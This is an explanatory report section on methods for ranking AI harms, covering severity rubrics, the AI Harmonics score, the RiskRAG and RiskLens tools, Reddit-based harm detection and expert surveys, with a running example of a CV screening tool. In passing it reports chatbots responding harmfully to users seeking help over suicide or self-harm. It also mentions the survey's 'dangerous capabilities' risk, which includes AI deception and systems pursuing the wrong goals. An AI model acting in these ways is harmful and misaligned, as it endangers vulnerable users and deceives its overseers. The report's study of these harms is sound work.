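A severity-first ranking is only as good as its severity scores, and people often disagree about them, as the raters in the Farsight and AI LEGO studies did. A severity rubric is meant to reduce this disagreement by giving each level a description in words or numbers, called an anchor.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker applies a rubric to about 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database. According to its *Harm Taxonomy*, a language model rates each incident in 13 categories of harm, on five levels from negligible to catastrophic. The first ten categories draw on work by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The tracker adds psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

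MIT FutureTech, a research group that used a similar rubric in a survey of experts, has published the anchors for the original ten categories. These are four of them, slightly shortened:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Differential treatment | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Noticeable bias at most | Contained breach of basic data at most |
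| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Clear to systemic discrimination | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread to institutionalised discrimination | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions | Over 1 million people, up to the collapse of privacy in a society |
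| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Systemic oppression worldwide | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

Numerical anchors are easier to apply than verbal ones. A leak of 100,000 applications is clearly at level 3 for privacy. The numbers for money have a gap, though, so a $50 billion loss would fall between levels 4 and 5. Verbal anchors leave more room for argument. If the screening tool marks down one group at one company, a rater could reasonably call that "systemic" discrimination, at level 2, or "institutionalised" discrimination, at level 3.

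*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) reports spot checks of the tracker's language model, which suggested that its rating on the scale differed by one or two points from a person's in about 20% of incidents. These differences were more common in categories that depend on wording. The MIT AI Incident Tracker now reports that the model agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* points to a deeper reason for the difference between categories: nobody can directly observe intangible harms, so data on them is less consistent. A team may feel surer of its scores for injuries and financial losses than for discrimination, but that doesn't make discrimination less severe.

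### Comparing deaths, money and rights

The scale is for comparing harms within a category, such as one data leak with another. Mylius does not claim that a level means the same thing in every category. A team ranking a mixed list has to compare across categories, and may be tempted to treat all level 3 harms as equally severe.

The anchors at the top of level 3 are 99 deaths and a loss of $100 million, or about $1 million per death. At the top of level 4, they are a million deaths and $10 billion, or $10,000 per death. A team that treated the deaths and the financial loss at each level as equally severe would value each life a hundred times less in the larger disaster, probably without having decided to. MIT FutureTech ran into the same problem when it told its experts to use the highest level if several types of harm were possible, because that instruction makes sense only if the levels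 are comparable across types.

An older scale in the AI Incident Database uses a single set of levels for all types of harm. Its "moderate" level covers both injuries without deaths and material effects on money, property, politics or civil liberties. However, each rater has to decide what counts as a material effect.

A team could instead rank harms within each category and then discuss only the top few from each. In the example, the team would compare the data leak directly with the inaccessible form, preferably with applicants present. The rubric would shorten the discussion, but the team would still have to make the moral judgement itself.

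The team would also need finer anchors. On a scale that runs to a million deaths, fifty lost interviews would rank near the bottom, and most of the harms on the list would tie at level 1 or 2. The team could define its own lowest level as an applicant having to ask for help, and its highest as a whole group being unable to get work at the company. Anchors for single events also miss harms that build up slowly, such as job displacement, which is the MIT AI Incident Tracker's example, or recruiters gradually ceasing to read applications.

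### AI Harmonics

*AI Harmonics* takes a different approach, scoring whole categories of harm without putting a number on how bad any harm is. Its researchers used 816 expert annotations of incidents from AIAAIC, a public repository. Each annotation records a type of harm and a group it affected, such as workers or investors. Someone then has to put the nine groups in order, from those for whom harm counts as least severe to those for whom it counts as most severe. This order is the metric's ordinal input. The score for a category, called AIH, takes four steps:

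1. Arrange the groups from least to most severe.
2. Work out each group's share of the annotations in the category.
3. Draw a line from the bottom left corner of a graph. For each group in turn, move right by its share and up by one ninth.
4. Measure the area under the line. This is AIH, and a higher score means a higher priority.

In symbols, the line passes through the points (F(k), k/M), where M is the number of groups and F(k) is the combined share of the first k groups. AIH is the integral of that line from 0 to 1. Each group adds a strip to the area, with a width equal to its share and an average height of (k − 0.5)/M. Adding up the strips gives a simpler formula:

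AIH = (average rank of the affected groups − 0.5) ÷ number of groups

Suppose a team applies this to complaints about the screening tool, with the company ranked 1, recruiters 2 and applicants 3. Of ten complaints about lost opportunities, eight concern applicants and two concern recruiters. The average rank is 2.8, so AIH is (2.8 − 0.5) ÷ 3, or 0.77. If the team swapped the ranks of recruiters and applicants, the same ten complaints would score 0.57.

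AIH measures how high the affected groups come in the chosen order. *AI Harmonics* presents it as a measure of how far severe harm is concentrated, which is true only in a limited sense. With nine groups, a category that harms only the middle group scores 0.5, and so does one that harms all nine equally. The score doesn't depend on what happened to the people affected, so a worker's death and a worker's bruise count the same. It also doesn't depend on how many incidents a category has, because it uses only shares.

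The researchers' order, which they call illustrative, puts artists and content creators at the bottom. Vulnerable groups come third from the top, below government and, at the very top, the general public. The researchers also calculated the lowest and highest scores that each category could get from any order of the groups:

| Category | AIH with the researchers' order | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
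|---|---|---|---|
| Political and economic | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| Physical | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| Psychological | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Human rights and civil liberties | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Autonomy | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Financial and business | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.67 |

The researchers conclude that political and physical harms need the most urgent mitigation. Political harms score close to their maximum because the groups they mostly affect are at the top of the order. A different order could lower their score to as little as 0.13, below financial harms, which score at least 0.35 in any order.

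The researchers also swapped neighbouring groups up to five times, and the category rankings stayed almost identical, with correlations of at least 0.97. When they randomly deleted up to 80% of the annotations, the same categories stayed at the top and bottom. The ranking can therefore stay stable despite missing data and minor disagreements about the order of the groups. But a team that thinks harm to vulnerable people is worse than harm to government disagrees with that order more substantially, and should recalculate the scores with its own.

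A follow-up, *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026), reached different priorities using 1,498 incidents from the MIT tracker, which rates the severity of the harm itself. For direct harms, malicious content had the highest AIH, at 0.36. Harm to democracy and physical harm both scored 0.27, in the lower half of the ten categories.

Giudici and colleagues then used two other indices to combine direct, indirect and inferred harms, and the ranking almost reversed. Environmental harm came first and malicious content last. These indices measure how unevenly a category's incidents are spread across the five levels, so a category can score high even if most of its incidents are at the lowest level. Nearly every incident has the lowest rating for environmental harm, which includes incidents with no reported environmental harm. On one index, environmental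 harm scored 0.4612, while a category with every incident at the same level would score 0.4619. Environmental harm seems to have come first largely because so few incidents harmed the environment.

Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value on these indices does not by itself mean greater severity, so they are unsuitable for ranking by severity. The original AIH score is safer when it is calculated from ratings of the harm itself than from an ordering of groups, because it then gives an average severity.

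### Remote catastrophes and everyday harms

The main objection to ranking by severity first is that unlikely catastrophes can fill the top of the list. Suppose a language model adds an entry in which a hostile government steals the CVs and uses them to find and arrest exiles. The harm would be grave and irreversible, so a strict severity ranking would put it first, however unlikely it was. A model could write dozens of such entries, and the team might run out of money before it addressed the misread CVs that deprive fifty people of an interview every year.

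Part of the disagreement is about whether small harms to many people add up. If they do, enough lost interviews can outweigh one grave injury. But someone who compares people one at a time will reply that no single applicant suffers anything close to what an arrested exile would. The UN principles don't fully settle this, because they allow a harm to be severe through its scope alone but don't specify how many people it must affect. The Council of Europe suggests that a method for combining the factors may allow for both mild, widespread harms and grave harms that affect few people.

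One practical reply is to test whether a harm is plausible before ranking it. OpenAI's requirement for a causal path is a test of this kind, and it doesn't require a failure rate. The entry about exiles would stay on the list if the company receives applications from people who have fled such a government. Otherwise, the team could set it aside and record why.

Another is the tie-breaking rule already suggested for FMEA, which uses likelihood to order harms of equal severity. How much this changes depends on how broadly the team defines "equal". Using the scores from the FMEA worksheet, the seven harms on the main list would come out like this:

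| Method | Order of entries |
|---|---|
| RPN | 5, 8, 7, 9, 6, 4, with 1 unranked |
| Exact severity score, then likelihood | 4, then 1 and 7, then 5 and 8, then 9, then 6 |
| Severity in three bands (8–10, 5–7 and 1–4), then likelihood | 7 and 4, with 1 in the same band, then 5 and 8, then 9, then 6 |

With exact scores, the data leak comes first and likelihood hardly matters. With bands, the leak and the inaccessible form count as equally severe, so the form comes first because it is much more likely to cause harm. Wider bands give likelihood more influence, and with a single band the team would rank by likelihood alone. The team should therefore agree on the bands before it sees which harms they move up the ranking.

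Bands also suit imprecise scores, since a difference between 7 and 8 may only reflect who took part in the scoring. A harm near the edge of a band can still be put in the wrong one.

Addressing a high-ranked harm also need not use up the budget. The UN rule covers only the order in which a company responds, and a rare but grave harm may take little work to guard against. Deleting old applications after six months would limit both an ordinary leak and the theft of exiles' CVs, leaving time to fix the CV reader. Entry 1 is severe enough to be in the top band whatever the result of its missing test, so the team has good reason to run that test before release.

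## Ranking harms from records of past incidents

The screening tool has no track record yet, but other companies already sell software that screens applicants, and some of it has harmed people. A team can move a harm up its list if that harm has already occurred in a similar system.

One past incident is enough to show that a harm is plausible, and the incident report may describe who suffered and how badly. The report is much less useful for estimating how likely the harm is, because it rarely includes the number of times the system worked properly.

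Any method that ranks harms from past incidents must decide which past systems are similar enough to count and how much weight to give their failures. Farsight stopped at counting related news reports, but two later tools, RiskRAG and RiskLens, produce a ranking.

### How RiskRAG ranks risks

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *RiskRAG*, describe a tool that drafts a risk report for an AI model, which developers may then build into many products. Developers often publish a model with a model card, a document that describes what the model does and how to use it. In July 2024, Hugging Face, a site where people share models, had about 461,000 model cards. Only 14% of them had a section on risks, and 96% of those sections duplicated another card's. Rao and colleagues kept the 2,672 cards with distinct sections and added 649 incidents from the AI Incident Database. The tool then works in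 five steps:

1. It compares the new model's description with the cards and incidents, using embeddings, and retrieves the ten closest of each.
2. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, rewrites the risks in a standard form that begins with a verb, such as "undermines user trust by providing inappropriate suggestions". It adapts or drops risks that don't fit the new model, and labels those that came from incidents.
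3. ExploreGen suggests possible uses of the model. RiskRAG keeps the four likeliest and links each risk to the uses it could affect.
4. The tool collects mitigations from similar models' cards and links them to the risks.
5. It ranks the risks by how many of the four uses they affect, and gives higher priority to those that have caused harm in a recorded incident.

For example, disclosing sensitive personal data ranks above reproducing biases in the training data, because the first risk came from an incident and the second from a model card. The AI Incident Database also contains cases of bias, including photo software that labelled a Black couple as gorillas, so the order can depend on which ten incidents the tool retrieves.

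Rao and colleagues tested the retrieval on 215 popular models whose cards already listed risks, giving the tool only the models' descriptions. It found 75% of the listed risks, but only 20% of what it retrieved matched anything on the card. The researchers argue that many of the unmatched risks were real but missing from the cards, and their own reading of the results for ten popular models supported this.

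Counting uses makes sense for someone who publishes a general model and doesn't know what others will build with it. It is less helpful to a team with one product. The screening tool has a single use, so every harm on the team's list would score 1, and only the incident record would distinguish them. Even for a general model, the count gives broad risks higher scores than specific ones. A leak of personal data could affect all four uses while a misread CV affects one, but the count doesn't measure how bad either harm would be.

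### What people did with RiskRAG's reports

Rao and colleagues designed the report with 16 developers over five rounds, revising it after each. In every session, a developer considered whether to use a model for a chatbot that answers questions about applicants' CVs and helps filter them. Prioritising the risks became one of five design requirements. One developer wanted to see at a glance that "these three out of the six" were the major risks.

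In the first test, 50 other developers each wrote two emails asking their manager to approve a model for use in hiring, one using a RiskRAG report and one using the risk sections of an ordinary model card. Of these developers, 74% preferred RiskRAG. They also rated it significantly higher for prioritising risks effectively (p < 0.05). The largest differences, on a five-point scale, were for covering a wide range of risks (4.46 against 3.40) and offering clear mitigations (4.08 against 3.08). These ratings reflect how useful the report seemed to the developers, and nobody checked whether it ranked the risks correctly.

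In the second test, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between two models for a task such as describing photos on a news website. After making a first choice, they read about a related incident and a risk report, and could then change their minds. Every participant did this with both RiskRAG and the ordinary card. Developers changed their choice 82% of the time with RiskRAG and 76% with the ordinary card, and designers 70% and 62%. Media professionals did not change their choice more often with RiskRAG.

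The researchers had picked models of similar quality, so a changed choice was not necessarily a better one. Participants' written explanations are more informative. Three of the researchers scored them and found that developers and designers identified significantly more risks with RiskRAG. Developers and media professionals also became less confident after reading either report, and their confidence fell further with RiskRAG. The researchers attribute the larger fall to more careful thinking, but the difference was not statistically significant.

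All participants read about a past incident, regardless of which report they were given. The experiment therefore compares the two reports but can't isolate what incident records add to a ranking.

### How RiskLens ranks incidents

*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) starts from a product and ranks past incidents by their relevance to it. The data cover 10,443 AI products from Product Hunt, a site where companies announce new products, and 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC, the repository that *AI Harmonics* also used.

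GPT-4o first reads the description of the product and assigns one value to each of eight features. It has already done the same for the incidents. RiskLens then calculates a relevance score for each incident:

ŷ(P, I) = σ( Σ βᵢ mᵢ(P, I) + β_text sim(P, I) + b )

The symbols mean:

- P is the product and I is the incident;
- mᵢ(P, I) is 1 if the product and the incident have the same value for feature i, and 0 if they don't;
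- βᵢ is the weight of feature i, which the system learned from examples;
- sim(P, I) measures how similar the two descriptions are, using embeddings, and β_text is its weight;
- b is a constant that is the same for every pair;
- σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1, using σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ);
- ŷ(P, I) is the resulting relevance score.

The learned weights are:

| Feature | Example of a value | Weight |
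|---|---|---|
| Technology type | Language model | 1.178 |
| Application domain | Healthcare | 1.058 |
| Scale of operation | A whole company | 0.940 |
| Deployment setting | Web application | 0.859 |
| Output type | Classification | 0.762 |
| Target user group | Professionals | 0.650 |
| Model class | Transformer | 0.632 |
| Text similarity | Not a category | 0.503 |
| Interaction | Voice | 0.489 |

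Since b and σ don't affect the order, the team could compare two incidents by adding up their weights. Suppose an old desktop recruitment program rejected qualified women, and a chatbot on a shop's website insulted customers. The recruitment program matches the screening tool on application domain, user group and output type, for a total of 1.058 + 0.650 + 0.762 = 2.470. The chatbot matches it on technology type, deployment setting and scale, for a total of 1.178 + 0.859 + 0.940 = 2.977. Even if text similarity were 1 for the recruitment program and 0 for the chatbot, the program's total would rise only to 2.973. The chatbot would rank first, although the team could learn far more from the recruitment program.

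RiskLens shows the user the five incidents with the highest scores. A language model explains how each failure might occur in the new product and suggests mitigations. RiskLens also shows ratings of likelihood, harmfulness and urgency, which the user can change, but the formula doesn't use them.

A high score therefore means that an incident resembles the product, but that incident may have done little damage. The five incidents could also all involve the same harm. Instead of treating them as its top five priorities, a team would do better to use them as evidence when it scores the likelihood and severity of the harms on its own list.

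### One language model as teacher and judge

The weights came from 50,000 pairs of products and incidents. GPT-4o rated each pair from 1 to 5 on six qualities, which included contextual relevance, logical coherence and how well the application domains matched, but not severity. Tang and colleagues converted each pair's average rating into a label between 0 and 1 by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4, then trained the formula to predict these labels.

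They tested the result against a simpler method that ranks incidents by text similarity alone. For each comparison, GPT-4o saw one incident from each method, without knowing which was which, and picked the more relevant one:

| Test | Comparisons | RiskLens preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Top five incidents for 50 products left out of training | 246 | 86.2% |
| Top incident for 150 products from the twenty months after the training data | 150 | 85.3% |
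| Top five incidents, after adding 13 features and revising the judge's criteria | 245 | 91.4% |

RiskLens learned from labels supplied by GPT-4o, while the simpler method did not. If RiskLens had learned to imitate GPT-4o's opinions, we would expect it to have a high win rate whether or not those opinions were sound. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, found a related bias in language models that judge other models' writing. The judges tended to favour models trained on text that the judge itself had produced, although the effect almost disappeared for one of the three pairs of judges. The comparison with RiskLens is loose, because RiskLens selects existing incidents and has no writing style for a judge to recognise.

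Tang and colleagues checked GPT-4o's judgements by having one team member assess 50 comparisons from the first test and another verify the answers. Their answers matched GPT-4o's on 86% of the comparisons, with an agreement score of 0.71 after correcting for chance, so GPT-4o's preferences are unlikely to have been arbitrary. A stronger check would use several people from outside the project, each answering separately.

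The rise from 86.2% to 91.4% is also hard to interpret. The researchers used the same interviews to change both the features and the judge's criteria, so the new criteria covered things that the new version had learned to match. The later products are a better test of whether the method lasts, and the win rate hardly changed on them. But every test compared RiskLens with the same weak baseline, rather than with a current language model that reads a shortlist of incidents and picks the best five.

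The interviews came from a study with 21 graduate students and researchers who had experience with AI. Each drew a diagram of how they would assess a product's risks, explored RiskLens, and then revised the diagram. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including clarity and completeness. One participant said an earlier judgement had been "just like a gut feeling", but the incident reports made it easier to defend. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement could come from spending another hour on the task.

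Participants were less positive about prioritisation, giving an average rating of 3.52 to the idea that their method of prioritising had improved, compared with 4.24 for considering a broader range of risks. Two of them said the ratings of likelihood, harmfulness and urgency helped them prioritise. So even in the tool's own study, the help with ranking seems to have come from the familiar scores beside the incidents, and the incidents mainly gave people reasons for those scores.

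### Finding new harms on social media

AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database rely heavily on news reports, so a harm can affect many people before it appears there. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, look for harms in what people post online. They collected 5.7 million posts from 1,000 communities on Reddit, a discussion site, covering January 2025 to June 2026. A small language model from Google then did most of the work:

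1. It picked out 575,000 posts that seemed to describe harm from AI.
2. It summarised each post and noted details such as who was affected and how serious the writer seemed to think the harm was.
3. It extracted short topics from the summaries, merged similar ones, and arranged the 20,000 most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories.
4. It assigned each post to one or more of these.

The computing cost about $3,515. Two researchers checked samples from each stage:

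| Stage | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Picking out posts | 100 posts | 70% of the posts it kept described an AI harm, and it kept 97% of those in the sample that did |
| Summarising | 100 posts | 93% of summaries were accurate, and 96% included the main harm |
| Assigning categories | 129 labels on 60 posts | 89.2% of labels were correct |

The 97% figure is too high. Half of the sample consisted of posts the model had rejected, but in the full collection it rejected about nine posts for every one it kept. One of the 50 rejected posts in the sample described a harm. If the same share of all rejected posts do, the model missed about 100,000 posts describing a harm and found roughly 80% of the total. This estimate is very uncertain because it relies on a single post, but it shows how a balanced sample can make a filter look better than it is.

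Rowe and colleagues compared their categories with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a classification of 24 types of risk drawn from published research. Their categories fully covered 13 types, partly covered eight and missed three: concentration of power, environmental harm, and the welfare of AI systems. Reddit users mostly write about their own lives, which helps explain the gaps. The posts also described harms that the repository does not list, such as grief when a company withdraws an AI companion. Posts about this grief surged in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired the model for good.

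These surges appeared in the data within days. But the researchers analysed the posts afterwards, using categories built from the whole eighteen months. They have not yet shown that the system would detect a new kind of harm as it emerged.

The number of posts is also a bad measure of priority. Ranking by it would put the subcategory for minor annoyances (99,458 posts) above the one for severe mental health crises and self-harm (5,393 posts).

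The most useful subcategory for the screening tool is bias in automated hiring, which has 5,380 posts. One applicant spent nearly an hour recording interview answers and received a standard rejection within five minutes of submitting them. Another found it dehumanising to be turned down in less than a minute. The team had set aside entry 10, the stress of job hunting, and planned to revisit it if applicants complained about the tool itself. These complaints about similar tools are reason enough to add a new entry now: "Instant automatic rejections distress applicants."

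### What the records leave out

Only a small fraction of harms reach a public record. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged a US user's thoughts of suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two matching incidents for 2024. Using figures OpenAI published about ChatGPT, they estimated that there were about 2.4 million such conversations. The estimate assumes that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT and could be far off, but no reasonable correction would bring it close to two.

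New laws may not add much to public records of incidents. The EU AI Act requires some providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, but as Mengesha and colleagues point out, nothing obliges the authorities to share those reports with the public.

Press coverage strongly influences which harms get recorded. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. A small supplier of recruitment software could have no recorded incidents because no journalist has heard of it. Sudden and alarming events also attract more coverage than gradual ones. According to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines 1,331 incidents involving children, harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce a single event that anyone would report. Every account in that study came from a third party,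 such as a journalist or regulator, rather than from a child.

Press attention also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, notes that public interest in AI increases the number of reported incidents, while individual failures may get less coverage as AI becomes routine. A falling incident count could therefore mean that a type of system has become safer or that the press is covering its failures less.

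Even when an incident is recorded, the record may lack the detail a team needs. Public databases don't contain activity logs or descriptions of how the system worked, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), so readers can classify a failure but often can't find its cause. A team that reads about another company's tool rejecting qualified women may not be able to tell whether its own tool could fail for the same reason.

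### Counting uses as well as harms

A count of incidents means little without the number of times people used the system. Suppose one screening tool has ten reported wrongful rejections in a million applications, and another has two in 20,000. The second tool's reported rate is ten times as high, even though it has a fifth as many reports.

Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating harm and use separately. For the chatbots, they estimated:

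| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which people sought support over suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Those in which the chatbot responded harmfully | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

The number of harmful conversations rose by about two-thirds, while the rate of harm nearly halved. The researchers call this pattern "mitigating" because each use became safer. Allowing for uncertainty in the estimates, they put the probability of this pattern at 59% and the probability of "escalating", in which both the rate and the amount of use increase, at 10%. In most of the remaining cases, the data were too uncertain to classify.

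A regulator deciding where to send help would care about the extra 1.6 million conversations, while a team predicting what its own product will do needs the rate, which it can multiply by its expected number of users. Few companies publish the figures needed to calculate this rate.

### What each system does about these gaps

None of the three systems deals with all of these problems:

| Problem | RiskRAG | RiskLens | The Reddit system |
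|---|---|---|---|
| Under-reporting | Adds risks from model cards | Adds new incidents every month, from the same repository | Finds accounts that never reached the press |
| Press attention | No correction, though its researchers suggest combining several databases | No correction | Avoids the press, but Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated |
| Unknown number of uses | Counts kinds of use, not how often people use a system | No correction | Tracks each harm's share of posts, not its rate per use |
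| New kinds of harm | Keeps risks that have no incident, but ranks them lower | Can find a similar failure in another field | Builds its categories from the posts, so new ones can appear |

The treatment of new harms matters most for a ranking. RiskRAG gives a lower priority to risks with no recorded incident, which is reasonable if the technology has been in use for years and people would have noticed the harm. For a recent technology, an empty record may only mean that there hasn't been time for the harm to occur or be reported. RiskLens can partly make up for this by recommending incidents from other fields, though it can't recommend a failure that has never happened anywhere. In one test on a digital wallet, it recommended an incident in which users of a chatbot service could see each other's private conversations.

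Social media posts fill some of these gaps, but only when the person affected knows something went wrong. An applicant whose CV the tool misread receives an ordinary rejection, so they don't know there was an error to post about.

### Reading an empty record

A team can allow for this by asking who would have noticed a past case. For five of the harms on the main list, the answers might be:

| Harm | Who would notice | What an empty record suggests |
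|---|---|---|
| 1. Qualified applicants from one group lose interviews | Someone who compares results for many applicants | Very little, unless researchers have tested similar tools |
| 4. Applicants' personal data leaks | The company, and applicants once it warns them | Some evidence that leaks are uncommon |
| 5. Recruiters stop reading applications | Possibly a manager, after months | Almost nothing |
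| 7. Applicants who use screen readers cannot complete the form | The applicants, immediately | Some evidence, if people usually complain in public |
| 8. The tool misreads older CV formats | Almost nobody | Almost nothing |

A comparable past incident is a good reason to raise a harm's likelihood score, but a lack of incidents is a reason to lower it only if past cases would probably have become public. If the team lowered the score of every harm with no recorded incidents, misread CVs and inattentive recruiters would end up at the bottom of the list, because the victims never find out they were harmed.

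The team also can't use a similarity score to settle whether an incident is comparable. Tang and colleagues suggest asking which circumstances made the failure possible, whether the new product shares them, and what would prevent the same outcome. If the old recruitment program rejected women because it had learned from a company's past hiring decisions, the team should find out whether its own tool learned from similar records. If it did, entry 1 is more likely, and the team knows where to begin the test it still hasn't run.

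## Who does the ranking, and how their judgements are combined

So far, the team in the example has scored every harm itself. Its ranking therefore reflects what a few engineers and managers know and what they consider serious. The team could also ask outside experts, applicants or a language model. Their answers would sometimes conflict, and the team would have to decide how to combine them.

### What each ranker knows and misses

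| Who ranks | What they tend to know | What they tend to miss | Whose values enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product team | How the tool works and what the company can change | Effects on people unlike themselves | The company's, including its deadlines |
| Outside experts | How similar systems have failed | Details of this product and its users | Those of their field, and of whoever chose the panel |
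| Affected people | What a harm does to someone's life | Failures they can't see | Their own, which differ between groups |
| Language model | A wide range of published cases | Harms that nobody has written about, and facts missing from the prompt | Those in its training and its instructions |

Buçinca and colleagues point out that the job of foreseeing harms usually goes to engineers and project managers who have little time and no training for it. Even motivated teams can overlook effects on other people if their members have similar backgrounds. In 2020, the UK government used an algorithm to predict results for cancelled A-levels, the school exams that largely decide university places. It gave 40% of students lower grades than expected, and affected poorer students most. Families and teachers rushed to appeal, and universities had to cope with unexpected numbers of students. A team that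 considered only the accuracy of the grades would have missed many of these effects.

People affected by an AI system can't rank failures they never see, such as a misread CV. A team that asks job applicants to rank harms therefore needs to describe these failures to them first.

### Asking 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report the survey for which MIT FutureTech adapted its severity rubric. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can change their answers after seeing other people's. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a well-known colleague. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and had three rounds:

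1. In September 2025, the experts rated the risks and could explain their ratings.
2. In October, they saw charts of everyone's ratings and unsigned comments, and could revise their own.
3. In November, they did the same with the second round's results. In all, 214 experts completed every round.

The survey covered the 24 types of risk in the MIT AI Risk Repository. Experts rated severity only for risks they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five severity levels, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion.

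They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to address them. The five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual were:

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
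| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 10% or less |

"Competitive dynamics" means companies or states racing to release AI before it is safe. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception and weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or a system pursuing the wrong goals. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers only deliberate use by people. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could belong in both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", so two of the top three risks partly overlap.

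### How well the study separates the risks

The study doesn't put these five risks in a clear order. Only 0.05 points separate the first from the fifth, and a 17% chance of catastrophe falls within all five intervals.

A cut-off based on the chance of catastrophe wouldn't shorten the list much either. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and with mitigations all 24 still had at least a 5% chance. Saeri and colleagues describe 10% as a reference level for comparing risks and warn that small changes to the severity rubric could move some risks across it.

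Averaging severity also assumes that the levels of an ordinal scale are evenly spaced. Suppose one expert is certain that a risk will cause level 3 harm, which means at most 99 deaths, while another gives a 50% chance to level 1 and a 50% chance to level 5, a catastrophe. Both estimates have a mean of 3. The results show a milder version of this problem, in which false information has almost the same mean severity as dangerous capabilities but a much lower chance of catastrophe.

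Different experts rated different risks, which makes the ratings harder to compare. Only 34 experts claimed expertise in environmental harm, compared with 163 in AI's lack of transparency. Saeri and colleagues add that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried about AI. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do.

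The order changed when the experts answered a different question. All of them saw the full list and picked up to three risks that concerned them most:

- weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts);
- power centralisation (23.5%);
- disinformation and influence (22.1%);
- loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6%);
- dangerous capabilities (21.6%).

Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this question but twentieth by severity. Experts may have worried more about risks outside their own field, or about effects that the rubric doesn't capture. For instance, the rubric has no category for harm to AI systems, and Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the low ratings for AI welfare as a judgement that it is unimportant.

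The experts agreed more when they rated how vulnerable different groups were to each risk. They reached consensus on 81% of the group-risk pairs with a median rating of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those rated "moderately vulnerable". A similar panel might help the team in the example identify which applicants are most exposed, but it would be less useful for ordering the harms in the middle of the list.

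### How mitigations change the order

With mitigations, mean severity fell for every risk, but by different amounts. Competitive dynamics, which had been one of three risks tied at the top, dropped to a 7% chance of catastrophe. The only risks still above 10% were dangerous capabilities, weapons, power centralisation, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). The last two had been outside the top five before mitigations.

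A large drop may mean that a risk is easier to reduce, or only that it started higher. Saeri and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart. They also described the mitigations briefly, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

A team could score its own harms with and without mitigation, as long as it remembers that the mitigated score assumes the planned measures are carried out. The inaccessible form might score high without mitigation and close to zero with it, because a redesign would solve most of the problem. That low score would be a reason to carry out the redesign. Inattentive recruiters might still score high with mitigation, which would suggest that the planned measures are too weak.

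### Whether the public would choose a different order

The experts considered AI users and other affected people the most vulnerable to almost every risk, and gave AI developers, governments and regulators most of the responsibility for reducing those risks. But the panel was not representative of the people affected. Of those whose region was recorded, 79% were from North America or Europe and two were from Africa. About 68% of the panel were men.

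Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked 120 AI researchers and 400 registered US voters to rate 18 risks. The voters rated the risks as more likely and more damaging overall, but both groups thought that risks such as the collapse of civilisation were less likely than economic or ethical harms and would do more damage. The clearest difference was that voters put more weight on misuse, such as terrorists using AI weapons.

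A team that needs only a rough ranking might therefore get similar answers from either group. But if the team acts on every harm that scores above a fixed threshold, the public's higher ratings would lead it to act on more harms.

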